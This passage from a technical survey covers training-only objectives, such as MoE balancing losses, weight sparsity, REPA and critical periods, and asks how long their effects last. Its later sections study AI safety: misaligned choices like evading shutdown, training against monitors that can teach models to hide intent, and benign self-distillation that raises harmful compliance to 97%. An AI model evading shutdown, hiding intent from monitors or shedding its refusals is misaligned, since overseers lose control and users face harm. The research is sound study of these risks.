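Steerling-8B also doesn't show whether the trunk stays readable once the concept loss stops. Madsen and colleagues say that the model carried its interpretability constraints throughout training, and Guide Labs prepared labelled data for mid-training and post-training as well as pretraining. The scores above are for 1.35 trillion tokens of training, which matches the 1.2 trillion of pretraining plus the 150 billion of mid-training. Readability therefore seems to have lasted through mid-training, with the constraints still in place, but the scores don't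 cover post-training.

### Readable weights without labels

Training a model with sparse weights can make it readable without anyone choosing concepts in advance. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, describes models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. The parts of such a model have fewer connections to each other, so it should be easier to trace how the model performs a task.

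For a set of simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of each network as they could while keeping it able to do the task. The remaining part, called a circuit, was about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in dense models with a similar pretraining loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task. The two tests show that the circuit is both sufficient and necessary for the task, which is stronger causal evidence than Wei and colleagues provide for SIM-CoT's decoded steps.

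*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) compares individual weights in a sparse model that writes code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense ones.

Sparsity isn't strictly a training-only objective, because the zeros remain in the finished model. Ordinary fine-tuning can change any weight, so the zeros would not survive it unless the developer kept enforcing them. The OpenAI researchers tried to bring the benefit to ordinary models with "bridges", which are linear maps between the activations of an existing dense model and those of a sparse model trained alongside it. Training requires the pair to keep working when some layers come from one model and some from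 the other. People could then study the sparse model while the dense one remains in use, but their conclusions about the dense model would be only as good as the match between the two.

### What readability costs

SIM-CoT's decoder raised accuracy compared with other latent reasoning, but SIM-CoT becomes less accurate relative to text reasoning as models grow. It scored 2.1 points higher than text reasoning on GPT-2, and 7.6 points lower on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (64.1% against 71.7%). Text reasoning was also easier to monitor in Ferreira and colleagues' mathematics tests, so SIM-CoT's remaining advantage in the larger model is speed.

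Tighter supervision of the hidden steps can make a model less accurate and its answers less varied. CoLaR, another latent reasoning method, trains each vector to match the average of several tokens from a written solution. It was the only latent method in Cui and colleagues' tests that clearly relied on its vectors for both tasks. Noise in the vectors lowered its accuracy from 98.2% to 60.9% on ProsQA and from 25.2% to 3.3% in mathematics. Even without noise, its mathematics accuracy was less than half of SIM-CoT's. When Cui and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each mathematics problem from GPT-2 models, CoLaR gave 3.2 different answers on average and SIM-CoT gave 13.6. They conclude that stronger supervision reduces shortcuts but leaves less room for alternative solutions.

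Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Those models also differ in their data and most of their design, so the gap doesn't show how much the concepts reduce performance. The comparison of small models with and without the module measures the concepts' effect, but only on loss.

The OpenAI researchers compared sparse and dense models that had reached a similar loss. This is a fair way to compare the size of their circuits, but it doesn't show how much more compute a sparse model needs to reach that loss.

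| Approach | Best evidence that the model uses what people read | Scale of that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIM-CoT | Noise in the hidden steps greatly lowers accuracy in mathematics, but not on ProsQA | 1 billion parameters |
| Steerling-8B | Changing a concept has a predictable effect on the output, in the last step only | 8 billion parameters |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Small circuits are enough for a task, and removing them disrupts it | Simple tasks |

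The most complete causal evidence therefore comes from the simplest tasks. Steerling-8B is large enough to resemble models that people use, but its guarantee applies only after the trunk has done nearly all of the computation.

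## Evidence from released models

Many released language models were trained with losses that are used only during training. Developers mostly added these losses for accuracy or efficiency, not safety. One of the most common is the load-balancing loss in mixture-of-experts models. Many layers of these models contain a set of small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores, so each token uses only a fraction of the model's weights. Most leading open language models of 2026 have this design, according to *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026).

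### A loss that keeps every expert busy

Left alone, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, which then learn from more data and attract still more tokens. The usual remedy is the load-balancing loss,

$$L_{\text{bal}} = N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives that expert. Developers add this to the language-modelling loss with a small weight, such as 0.01.

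Suppose there are four experts and each token goes to one of them. If the router spreads the tokens evenly, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ is 0.25 and the loss is 1. If every token goes to the first expert, with average probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the loss is $4 \times 0.7 = 2.8$. The shares $f_i$ are computed from counts and have no gradient, so training lowers the loss by moving probability away from the busiest experts.

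Whether the loss penalises experts for specialising by subject depends on which tokens the developer counts together. Suppose a batch of computer code uses only experts 1 and 2, which each receive half the tokens, and the average probabilities for the four experts are 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. A batch of novels uses experts 3 and 4 in the same way. If the developer calculates the loss separately for each batch, it is $4 \times (0.5 \times 0.45 + 0.5 \times 0.45) = 1.8$ for each, and the gradient pushes both kinds of text towards all four experts. If the developer calculates it over both batches together, each expert's share of the tokens and average probability are both 0.25, so the loss is 1 and there is no such push.

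### Small batches and specialists

Most open-source training software calculated the loss separately on each processor. Large training runs split each batch across many processors, so one processor may hold only a few texts, often from a single subject. In *Demons in the Detail*, a study led by Alibaba's Qwen team, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) shared the counts between processors so that the loss covered a much larger and more varied batch. They compared the two methods in models with 3.4 to 43 billion parameters.

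With small-batch balancing, the router used most experts about equally often for literature, code and mathematics, and no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15. With balancing over the whole batch, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. Several kinds of Chinese text shared many of their most frequently used experts, few of which were among the most used for code. The models also performed better, with perplexity in the 15-billion-parameter model falling from 5.78 to 5.60 and its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rising from 48.1% to 54.3%.

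A larger batch contains more tokens as well as more subjects. To separate the two effects, Qiu and colleagues calculated the shares from a random sample of the whole batch, the size of a small batch. The smallest model's perplexity was 8.04, the same as with the whole batch, compared with 8.17 for ordinary small batches. The variety of the text therefore explains nearly all of the gain.

This is a good matched control, although the models were experimental and not released. The evidence on specialization is weaker than the evidence on performance, because it consists of selection frequencies. Qiu and colleagues didn't test whether removing the experts selected most often on mathematics would hurt performance on mathematics the most.

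They also switched between the two methods partway through training the smallest model for 100,000 steps:

| Sequences over which the loss was calculated | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 7.383 |
| 2, then 512 from step 50,000 | 7.322 |
| 2, then 512 from step 30,000 | 7.297 |
| 2, then 512 from step 10,000 | 7.283 |
| 512 throughout | 7.199 |
| 512, then 2 from step 50,000 | 7.373 |

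Relaxing the constraint after a tenth of training recovered only 54% of the difference between the two methods. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to routing patterns becoming fixed early. But a model trained for half its run under the looser constraint kept only about 5% of the advantage after switching to the tighter one, presumably because the new loss directly counteracted the specialization that had formed.

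### Experts in OLMoE and Mixtral

OLMoE is an unusually well-documented model, released with its data, code and intermediate versions. It has 6.9 billion parameters and 64 experts in each layer, eight of which process each token. While designing it, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (*OLMoE*, 2024) trained otherwise identical models with and without the balancing loss, which is used only in training. Without the loss, one expert in the first layer initially received every token. A second later received some of them, but the others remained almost unused and so learned little that was useful. The model with the loss also predicted text better.

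Some experts in the released model clearly specialize. One expert in its first layer processes nearly all tokens from scientific papers on arXiv, where an even spread would give it 12.5%. In a middle layer, individual experts favor religious words, words for family relationships, or place names. On general web text, tokens are spread much more evenly across experts.

Mixtral, an earlier model from Mistral AI, uses its experts at close to equal rates on every subject. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that this is because its experts started as copies of one network from an existing model. Qiu and colleagues instead count Mixtral among the models in which small-batch balancing prevented specialization. Both explanations are plausible, and comparing Mixtral with OLMoE can't show which is right, because the models also differ in their data, size and number of experts.

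Muennighoff and colleagues left out the load-balancing loss when they fine-tuned OLMoE to follow instructions, and measured its value before and after. On the fine-tuning data it barely changed, from 12.22 to 12.16, but on code from GitHub it rose from 13.85 to 14.85, so the load had become less even. The model also scored better than one fine-tuned with the loss (54.0 against 52.8 on average). The balance probably lasted because the routing was already settled. After 1% of pretraining, up to about 60% of the router's choices matched those of the final pretrained model. No model pretrained without the loss went through the same fine-tuning, so a retention score can't be calculated from these figures.

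### Balancing without a loss

A balancing loss can conflict with the language-modelling loss. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, proposed an alternative that adds no gradient. Each expert has a bias, a number added to its score only when the router selects experts. After every batch, the training program lowers the bias of each expert that received more than the average number of tokens and raises the others, by 0.001 each time.

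In a 1-billion-parameter model, perplexity was 9.50 with the bias and 9.56 with a balancing loss. The busiest expert received 4% more than its fair share of tokens with the bias and 72% more with the loss. However, Wang, Gao and colleagues defined their loss over single sequences, while the bias responded to whole batches, so the difference in scope may partly explain the result. Qiu and colleagues tested the bias at both scopes. Perplexity was 8.52 with small batches and 8.08 with the whole batch, close to the 8.04 from a whole-batch loss. In their models, the scope of the balancing mattered more than the choice between a loss and a bias.

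Hernanz compiled the methods used in six recent open models from their reports and published settings:

| Model | Balancing method |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | Bias and a balancing loss |
| GLM-5.3 | Bias and a balancing loss |
| Kimi K3 | Bias calculated from the router's scores |
| MiMo-V2.6 | Bias |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Balancing loss |
| IQuest-Q1 | Not stated |

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the model's loss is slight and prevents extreme imbalance within a single sequence. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that also combines a bias with a loss of this kind. A weak local loss can save training time, because uneven loads leave some processors waiting for others. In the 43-billion-parameter Qwen experiment, balancing over a large batch slowed training by 5.8%. Adding a small-batch loss at 1% of the main balancing weight reduced the slowdown to 2.6%,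 with little effect on performance.

Neither method guarantees balance in later training. Xiaomi froze MiMo-V2.6's router during reinforcement learning after one expert had reached 16 times its fair share.

### A mark on the router's weights

A loss can affect a finished model only through the weights, whereas the bias values stay in the model as separate numbers. The two methods could therefore balance loads equally well but produce different routers.

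Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, analyse this difference. Suppose every token's activation is $h = \mu + \xi$, where $\mu$ is the same for all tokens and $\xi$ varies. If $w_i$ is the router's row of weights for expert $i$, the expert's score before any bias is

$$w_i^\top h = w_i^\top \mu + w_i^\top \xi$$

The first term gives every token the same preference among experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove, for a simplified version of the loss and small scores, that near-perfect balance requires $w_i^\top\mu$ to be about equal for all experts. The loss therefore trains the router to ignore the direction that tokens share. A bias can instead subtract the preference without changing the weights.

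In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a balancing loss, the tokens' activations become more alike in deeper layers, and the router suppresses the direction they share. Trinity Mini and Moonlight, which were balanced without that loss, showed no such suppression.

This is what the theory predicts, but the models were also trained with different optimizers. OpenAI's model used AdamW and the other two used Muon. In Trinity Mini, activations did not grow more alike with depth, so the router may have had less to suppress. Hernanz shows that the optimizer alone can have a large effect. In small models trained from the same starting weights on the same batches, the average cosine similarity between inputs to the first router was about 0.4 with Muon and 0.07 with AdamW. A proper test of the loss would hold the optimizer fixed and train one model with the loss and one with the bias.

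Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick also doubt that people can infer much from a model's choice of experts. When different models answered the same mathematics question, their patterns of expert use overlapped by about 60%, no more than for entirely different questions. In deeper layers, unrelated prompts sometimes activated almost the same experts. Experts that specialize in a subject can still show up in averages over thousands of texts, as in OLMoE, but a safety monitor has to classify one text at a time.

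### Extra prediction modules in large models

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a very large open model trained with multi-token prediction. According to DeepSeek's report, users can discard the extra prediction module and run the main model alone, or keep it for speculative decoding, in which the module drafts the next few tokens and the main model checks them together. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the same module and training objective.

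Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses its module to draft tokens. The Qwen team reports in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) that, with four drafting steps, the main model accepted an average of 4.07 tokens per round. To reduce the compute needed for drafting, the team adopted a method from GLM-5, another open model that drafts tokens this way.

Removing a training-only module leaves the trunk unchanged, but it is much less clear whether the module's loss left useful features there during training. For V3, DeepSeek trained smaller test models with and without a multi-token prediction module, which it discarded before testing. The models trained with the module scored higher on most benchmarks, but benchmark scores don't show how the trunks differed.

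The evidence about trunks comes from the much smaller models described earlier. It includes the backward-searching circuit that Huang and colleagues found and the lower effective rank that Teoh measured in the output matrix. Anyone could measure the effective rank of DeepSeek-V4's output matrix, since its weights are public, but the result would be hard to interpret without a second DeepSeek-V4 trained only on next-token prediction, which would be extremely expensive to make.

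### What developers disclose

Developers describe some training-only signals in detail, especially those that make a model faster. To handle long texts, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has an indexer, a small component that selects which blocks of earlier text each token should attend to. The Qwen team trained it with a loss on the model's internal signals,

$$L_{\text{index}} = \text{KL}\left(\hat{a} \,\|\, \text{softmax}(I)\right)$$

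where $\hat{a}$ is how the model's own attention was distributed over the blocks and $I$ contains the indexer's scores. For the first 1,000 steps only the indexer learned, so this loss could not change the rest of the model. The team then trained the whole model for 8,000 steps, about 200 billion tokens, while the indexer restricted what it could attend to. The average score on eight benchmarks was 76.8, compared with 75.9 for a version with full attention.

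This loss fits a new component to the model's existing attention, whereas the probe penalties in the safety experiments reward the model for looking harmless to a monitor. Its use shows that large-scale training already includes losses on model internals, but provides no evidence about whether training against a monitor is safe.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes teacher models that were used only in training. DeepSeek first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming. It then trained a single student, the only model users receive, to match the specialists on the student's own answers by minimizing the reverse KL divergence.

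Some developers have also disclosed safety-related training choices. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it was using inoculation prompting to train its Claude models. OpenAI reported in its August 2025 model card for gpt-oss that it had put no direct optimization pressure on the models' written reasoning, because such pressure can teach a model to hide bad intentions. That decision does not cover losses on activations.

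Outsiders can rarely use these statements to measure an effect. A company may change its data, model size and several training methods between releases, and the finished weights don't come with a record of every loss and prompt. Even ordinary engineering choices can be hard to establish. To infer which optimizer trained GLM-5.3's router, Hernanz had to follow references back to the report on GLM-4.5 and assume that the settings hadn't changed since. So a report that doesn't mention a probe penalty or a special training prompt is only weak evidence that the developer didn't use one.

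## What survives when training continues without the objective

Retention is the share of an objective's effect that remains after further training without it. Calculating it requires scores for the model and its matched control, both when the objective stops and after the further training. Few studies report all four scores. Some compare the model with one that kept the objective to the end, and others have no control. The studies' results vary greatly, depending on when in training the objective was active and whether the later training pushed against it.

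### Weight decay that stops early

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, trained two kinds of small image classifier for 200 epochs and used weight decay for only part of the run. When they stopped weight decay after about 100 epochs, the test error was about 5%, as low as with weight decay throughout. When they applied it only for the last 150 epochs, the error was about 7%, no better than without it.

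A convex model would behave in the opposite way, because only the final loss would matter. After the penalty stopped, the overall size of the networks' weights changed considerably, yet their accuracy stayed the same. So the direct effect of weight decay, smaller weights, largely disappeared while its indirect effect on accuracy survived. Measuring retention by the size of the weights would therefore have led to a different conclusion than measuring it by test error.

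Randomly cropping and flipping the images for 50 epochs helped about equally at any point in training, whereas weight decay had to come early.

Part of the pattern may come from the learning rate, which Golatkar and colleagues reduced by 3% after every epoch. By epoch 100, the rate was about a twentieth of its original value, so later training could change the network less. The results were similar when they lowered the rate in a few large drops instead, but a test with a constant rate was inconclusive because the network didn't converge. They measured accuracy and properties of the weights, not features, so their results don't show whether early weight decay left different features in the trunk.

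### Damage that later training can't repair

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained a network on blurred images, then on sharp ones for another 160 epochs. The control was trained only on the sharp images, also for 160 epochs. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and in the worst case it made three times as many errors as the control. A 40-epoch period of blur did the most damage when it began around epoch 30, and little or none when it came late.

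To see what had changed, they estimated how strongly the output depends on the weights in each layer. If $\delta w$ is a small change to the weights, the resulting change in the network's predictions is approximately

$$\text{KL}(p_{w+\delta w} \,\|\, p_w) \approx \delta w^\top F\,\delta w$$

where $F$ is called the Fisher information matrix. Larger entries for a layer mean that the network relies more on that layer's weights. In a normally trained network, the middle layers mattered most. After a blurred start, the top layer dominated, presumably because the lower layers had no fine detail to work with. When the blur ended early, the middle layers regained their importance. When it ended late, the balance between the layers hardly changed, even though the network now saw sharp images.

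This is good evidence that an early condition can fix how a network divides its work between layers. It may be weaker evidence about safety features, because not every early condition had this effect. When Achille and colleagues turned the images upside down or shuffled the labels, instead of blurring the images, the network recovered soon after they restored the correct data. These changes leave edges and textures intact and affect only what the network does with them. A feature such as harmful intent is probably more like an object category than a texture, so later training may be able to change it fairly easily.

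Developers would like to know when such a period ends, so that they can stop paying for expensive training methods. Fukase, Gama and colleagues (2025), in *One Period to Rule Them All*, track how far the weights $\theta_i$ after epoch $i$ have turned away from their random starting values $\theta_0$:

$$1 - \frac{\theta_0 \cdot \theta_i}{\|\theta_0\|\,\|\theta_i\|}$$

This distance grows quickly at first and then levels off. They rescale both axes and take the critical period to end where the curve's slope reaches 45 degrees. Stopping their extra data augmentation there, and in some runs also training on fewer images, cut training time by up to 59.67% with little loss of accuracy. They chose the 45-degree threshold from initial experiments, so it is a practical rule and doesn't explain why the period ends. They kept ordinary cropping and flipping throughout and stopped only the use of several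 altered copies of each image, so this is a milder test than removing a regularizer completely.

### Alignment losses in image generators

Diffusion transformers, which generate images by removing noise step by step, provide a clearer case of a representation loss that developers switch off partway. *Representation Alignment for Generation* (2024) introduced the loss, known as REPA. A frozen image-recognition model produces features $y$ for each patch of a clean image. A small head $g$ maps the generator's activations $h$ for the noisy version to the same space, and the loss is lower the more similar the two are:

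$$L_{\text{REPA}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\cos\left(y_n,\ g(h_n)\right)$$

The generator learns several times faster with this loss, and it needs neither the head nor the teacher when it is used.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *REPA Works Until It Doesn't* that the loss can become a hindrance. They also trained the generator to copy the teacher's attention patterns, then stopped both losses halfway through a 100-epoch run. The table shows the FID, which measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, so lower is better.

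| Training | After 40 epochs | After 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 24.3 | 14.8 |
| Features aligned throughout | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| Features and attention aligned throughout | 9.9 | 8.1 |
| Features and attention aligned for 50 epochs | 9.9 | 5.3 |

Comparing the aligned model with a control trained without alignment gives a rough estimate of retention. The gap between their scores was 14.4 points at epoch 40, shortly before the losses stopped, and 9.5 at epoch 100, so about two thirds of it remained. Both models improved over that period, and the gap shrank because the control improved faster. Retention below 1 can therefore mean either that an effect is fading or that the control is learning the same thing more slowly, and telling which requires looking at each model's score separately.

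With the feature loss alone, Wang and colleagues found that removing it after 100,000 steps gave worse results than keeping it, but removing it after 400,000 gave better results. They attribute this to the teacher, which was trained to recognise objects and ignores fine detail that the generator eventually has to learn. In support of this, almost all of the early benefit remained when they gave the teacher only blurred images.

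They also report that the alignment gradient at first agrees weakly with the main gradient, then becomes perpendicular to it and finally opposes it. For images with only a little noise, the cosine between the two was at most 0.07 at 100,000 steps, so a developer would need a very precise measurement to decide when to stop.

The size of the benefit from stopping alignment early is also uncertain. At 400,000 steps, the generator with continuous alignment still had the better FID, 5.5 compared with 7.3 for the one whose alignment stopped at 250,000 steps. By 500,000 steps, its FID had worsened to 8.1, while the other generator's had improved to 5.3. Such a large change in a fifth of the run suggests that a single comparison can mislead. In two smaller generators, stopping early improved FID by less, from 21.3 to 19.6 and from 8.9 to 7.9.

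Developers already use the schedule. *Motif-Video 2B* (2026) describes a video generator trained with REPA on images and low-resolution video, then without it from 360p upwards. Its developers make the same argument, that the teacher helps while the generator's representations are unstructured but later holds the generator back.

These results show that a temporary representation loss can produce lasting gains in image quality, but they do not show whether the generator's features stay close to the teacher's after the loss ends. *Representation Alignment for Generation* used linear probes to measure how well the aligned features distinguish objects. Repeating those probes on both the generator and its control at intervals after the loss stops would directly measure retention.

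### Pretraining on stories about well-behaved AI

Few experiments on language models remove an auxiliary objective and then continue training. In Teoh's study, a model trained with extra prediction heads still had a small advantage on programming problems 21 billion tokens after the heads were discarded, but Teoh didn't measure the same score when they were removed. The closest example from safety research changes the training text instead of adding a loss.

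Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well. All the models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations followed by preference training on 270,000 pairs of answers. Finally, the researchers gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting or evading a shutdown, and counted how often the models chose the misaligned one.

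| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices before post-training | Misaligned choices after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 34% |
| With documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 9% |

The gap fell from 36 points to 25, a retention of about 0.69. This figure is rough because the second column comes from tests with an added prompt asking the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. As with the image generators, the gap shrank because the control improved.

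The documents described situations similar to those in the test, so some of the initial effect could be recall. But on 1,503 questions for which the researchers wrote no documents, misaligned choices before post-training still fell from 40% to 6%. The test is a poor guide to what a capable model would do, since it asks for a single choice between two written options. The researchers trained one model per condition and examined only the models' answers, not their activations. They released the models, so others can look for the difference in the activations.

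Documents about badly behaved AI raised misaligned choices from 45% to 51% before post-training. After post-training, however, this model chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary one, so its retention would be negative. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned more about bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. If so, a change in a model before post-training may not predict even the direction of the change afterwards.

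The timing results differ from those for weight decay. The researchers added the good documents only in the last tenth of base training, or only in a final stage of 1 billion tokens. Adding the documents late changed the base models more than spreading them throughout training. After post-training, the model that saw them from the start made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model that saw them only in the final stage, although the second model read about a tenth as many. This hints that the effect of early exposure lasts slightly better, but a two-point difference between single models is weak evidence.

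One plausible reason for the contrast is that weight decay influences which general solution a network learns, whereas the documents teach specific associations that a trained network can still learn. An auxiliary loss may therefore have to act early to build a basic feature, while training that attaches a response to an existing feature can come late.

The post-training in this experiment was close to neutral, because its safety examples were mostly about toxic or dangerous requests, not the deception and power-seeking covered in the added documents. Tice and colleagues report that the effect also lasted through further training on harmless data. But alignment pretraining did not prevent emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned the models on narrowly harmful examples, so it seems to protect much less against training that opposes it.

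### Ordinary training can weaken refusals

Safety training also becomes a removed objective when a developer goes on to train the model on something else. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on benign instructions could weaken its refusals. Later researchers reported the same problem after training on harmless reasoning data.

In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (October 2026), Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang trained models on their own answers, with a short harmless phrase as the teacher's only extra information. After each update, the new model became the next teacher. The models initially refused or safely answered every harmful request used in training, and adding the phrase to a prompt didn't make them more compliant.

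Even so, Qwen3-14B's compliance with harmful requests in a separate test rose from 31% to as much as 97%, and compliance by Phi-4, a Microsoft model of the same size, rose from 26% to 94%. Performance on mathematics and instruction-following tasks remained intact. When a control phrase told the teacher not to help, compliance stayed about the same or fell. Without a phrase, the teacher and the student would make identical predictions and nothing would change, so the effect must come from how the phrase alters the teacher's probabilities.

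The change was largest in the first few tokens of an answer, where Fu and colleagues also found the largest differences between safety teachers and their students. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think the phrase slightly shifts these tokens and repeated training amplifies the shift. This would fit He and colleagues' finding that even irrelevant text makes a teacher less hesitant, but neither study traced the effect through the model's activations.

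Safety declined more in larger models. Compliance fell slightly in the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) but rose by 64 points in the largest (32 billion). The researchers reported the checkpoint with the highest combined harmfulness scores on validation questions, so the figures describe the worst point of each run. Training only on random harmless requests had no such effect, but training on some selected harmless requests did. A developer therefore can't tell from the content of the data alone whether further training will preserve safety.

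### Hidden or erased

A model that stops refusing may have lost the features behind refusal, or it may still have them but no longer use them. Behavioural tests would show low retention in both cases, while a probe would show it only in the first.

Li, Si and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* that training in reasoning hides safety features without removing them. They studied two small models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions. On one test, the models gave harmful answers to 33% and 45% of requests. Adding safety reminders and examples to the prompt lowered these rates to 17–27% for the first model and 23–34% for the second. These additions also lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5 to 13 points, which the researchers took as a sign that reasoning and safety were competing.

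They then scored how much each weight matters for reasoning by multiplying its size by the strength of its input. Removing the highest-scoring weights made both models clearly safer, while removing a random 20% of the weights made no difference.

This intervention supports the idea that something useful for safety had survived, but the random control is not a close match. When choosing which weights to remove, the researchers spared those that mattered most for safe answers to AdvBench requests, then used AdvBench as one of their two tests. Damage to reasoning could also make a model less able to produce a detailed harmful answer. A better comparison would remove weights that matter for some other ability while sparing the same safety weights.

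Li and colleagues used the damaged model as a teacher for the original. Their loss pulls the original model's activations on harmful requests towards the safer model's and holds its activations on reasoning problems in place:

$$L = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right)L_{\text{align}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_{\text{retain}}$$

Here $t$ is the current step, $T$ the total number of steps and $\alpha$ the overall strength. Training starts with the safety term alone and ends with the two terms equally weighted. It updates a small set of added weights in a few layers and requires no safe example answers for the model to copy. The researchers report that the method made four reasoning models and a medical model much safer without harming their specialist skills.

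It is easier to explain why so little training restores safety if the features still exist. But the study didn't measure safety before the reasoning training, so its results can't show how much of the original safety survived. A probe for harmful requests, fitted separately to each model before and after its reasoning training, would help to distinguish a feature that was hidden from one that the repair rebuilt.

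### A pull back towards pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that safety training fades so easily because pretraining involves much more data, so models tend to return to what they learned there. They call this tendency elasticity and compare it to a stiff spring joined to a weak one, where the weak spring does most of the stretching.

Their theorem treats a model as a way of compressing its training data. Let $\gamma_{\text{pre}}$ and $\gamma_{\text{align}}$ measure how poorly it compresses the pretraining and alignment data, and let $l$ be the amount of new data relative to the alignment data. When $l$ is small,

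$$\frac{d\gamma_{\text{align}}}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_{\text{pre}}}{dl}\right), \quad k = \frac{|D_{\text{pre}}|}{|D_{\text{align}}|}$$

where $\Theta$ means that the two sides grow in proportion. With a thousand times more pretraining data than alignment data, new data would damage the fit to the alignment data roughly a thousand times as fast.

The theorem assumes that the model learns from all three datasets together. In real fine-tuning, the model usually trains on only the newest dataset, and earlier data affect it only through its existing weights. Data volume alone also can't explain what survives, because in the alignment pretraining experiment, the effects of final-stage documents lasted almost as well as those of ten times as many documents spread over the whole run.

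The experiments support part of the account. Ji and colleagues saved models at three points during fine-tuning, then trained earlier models on later models' answers and later models on earlier models' answers. Training later models on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that the model tends to return to its earlier state.

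In a second test, models were trained on varying amounts of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on a smaller set of the opposite kind. Models with more of the first training started out better but declined faster, and the decline later slowed. The initial decline was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

This shows that a larger initial effect doesn't guarantee better retention under opposing training. It is weaker evidence for a return to pretraining in particular, since negative reviews would teach any model to write negatively. Neutral data would make a cleaner test, because the content of the examples could not then cause a return towards the original behaviour. The researchers measured losses and outputs but not representations, so a model that seems to have returned to its earlier state could still differ internally.

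*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) examines individual training examples and reports that most of the reversion comes from those where the safety-trained model's predictions differ most from the target. If this holds up, developers may be able to improve retention by choosing later training data carefully, without changing the original safety training.

### Similar refusals from different circuits

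Safety objectives may also differ in durability, because they can produce refusals in different ways. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models of 8 to 9 billion parameters with three methods: imitating safe answers, imitating answers preceded by reasoning about safety, and ORPO, which trains a model to prefer one answer over another.

They first measured the refusal direction, the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests. In all three models, the directions after plain imitation and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction after training with reasoning. They then swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts and measured the effect, to find which parts of a model drive its refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest effect after plain imitation came from an attention head that suppressed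 refusal. After training with reasoning, it came from one of the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately. After ORPO, the effect was spread over many such blocks.

Attacks from one benchmark also succeeded at different rates against the Llama model: 34.3% after imitation without reasoning, 6.7% after imitation with reasoning and 1.2% after ORPO. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so it used a different set of 11,179 prompts, and some of its advantage could come from the data. The two kinds of imitation are a closer comparison because they used the same 20,000 prompts, but adding reasoning lengthens the training text as well as changing the target.

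A spread-out circuit may survive further training better than a concentrated one, because a small change to the weights would be less likely to disable it. This is a guess, since Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks and steering, not further training. Their results do show why removing a single refusal direction, as in the earlier test of models trained against probes, may have different effects depending on how a model was trained.

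Even a single training run doesn't settle on one circuit. *SafeEvo* (2026) tracks refusal circuits in Llama-3-8B over the first several checkpoints of safety fine-tuning. At a given checkpoint, several circuits with only partly overlapping components could support refusal, and their composition changed gradually during training. Some of the differences between Nguyen and colleagues' models could therefore reflect which of several working circuits the circuit-discovery method happened to find. Repeating each training method with a new random seed would show how much circuits vary when the objective stays the same.

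Because of this redundancy, a model could keep refusing after further training even if the circuit responsible changes, or if the model loses that circuit and relies on another. Measuring a single circuit before and after the training would underestimate how much of the ability remains.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Some fine-tuning leaves a trace that is easy to find even on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models. They trained 20 of these on false facts, for example about baking, and took the other 13 from earlier studies, including some that give risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens.

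Adding this difference to the model's activations made the model write text resembling its fine-tuning data. An AI agent that saw the results and could question the model identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. Without the activation differences, the agent identified it in 39% of cases, even with ten times as many questions.

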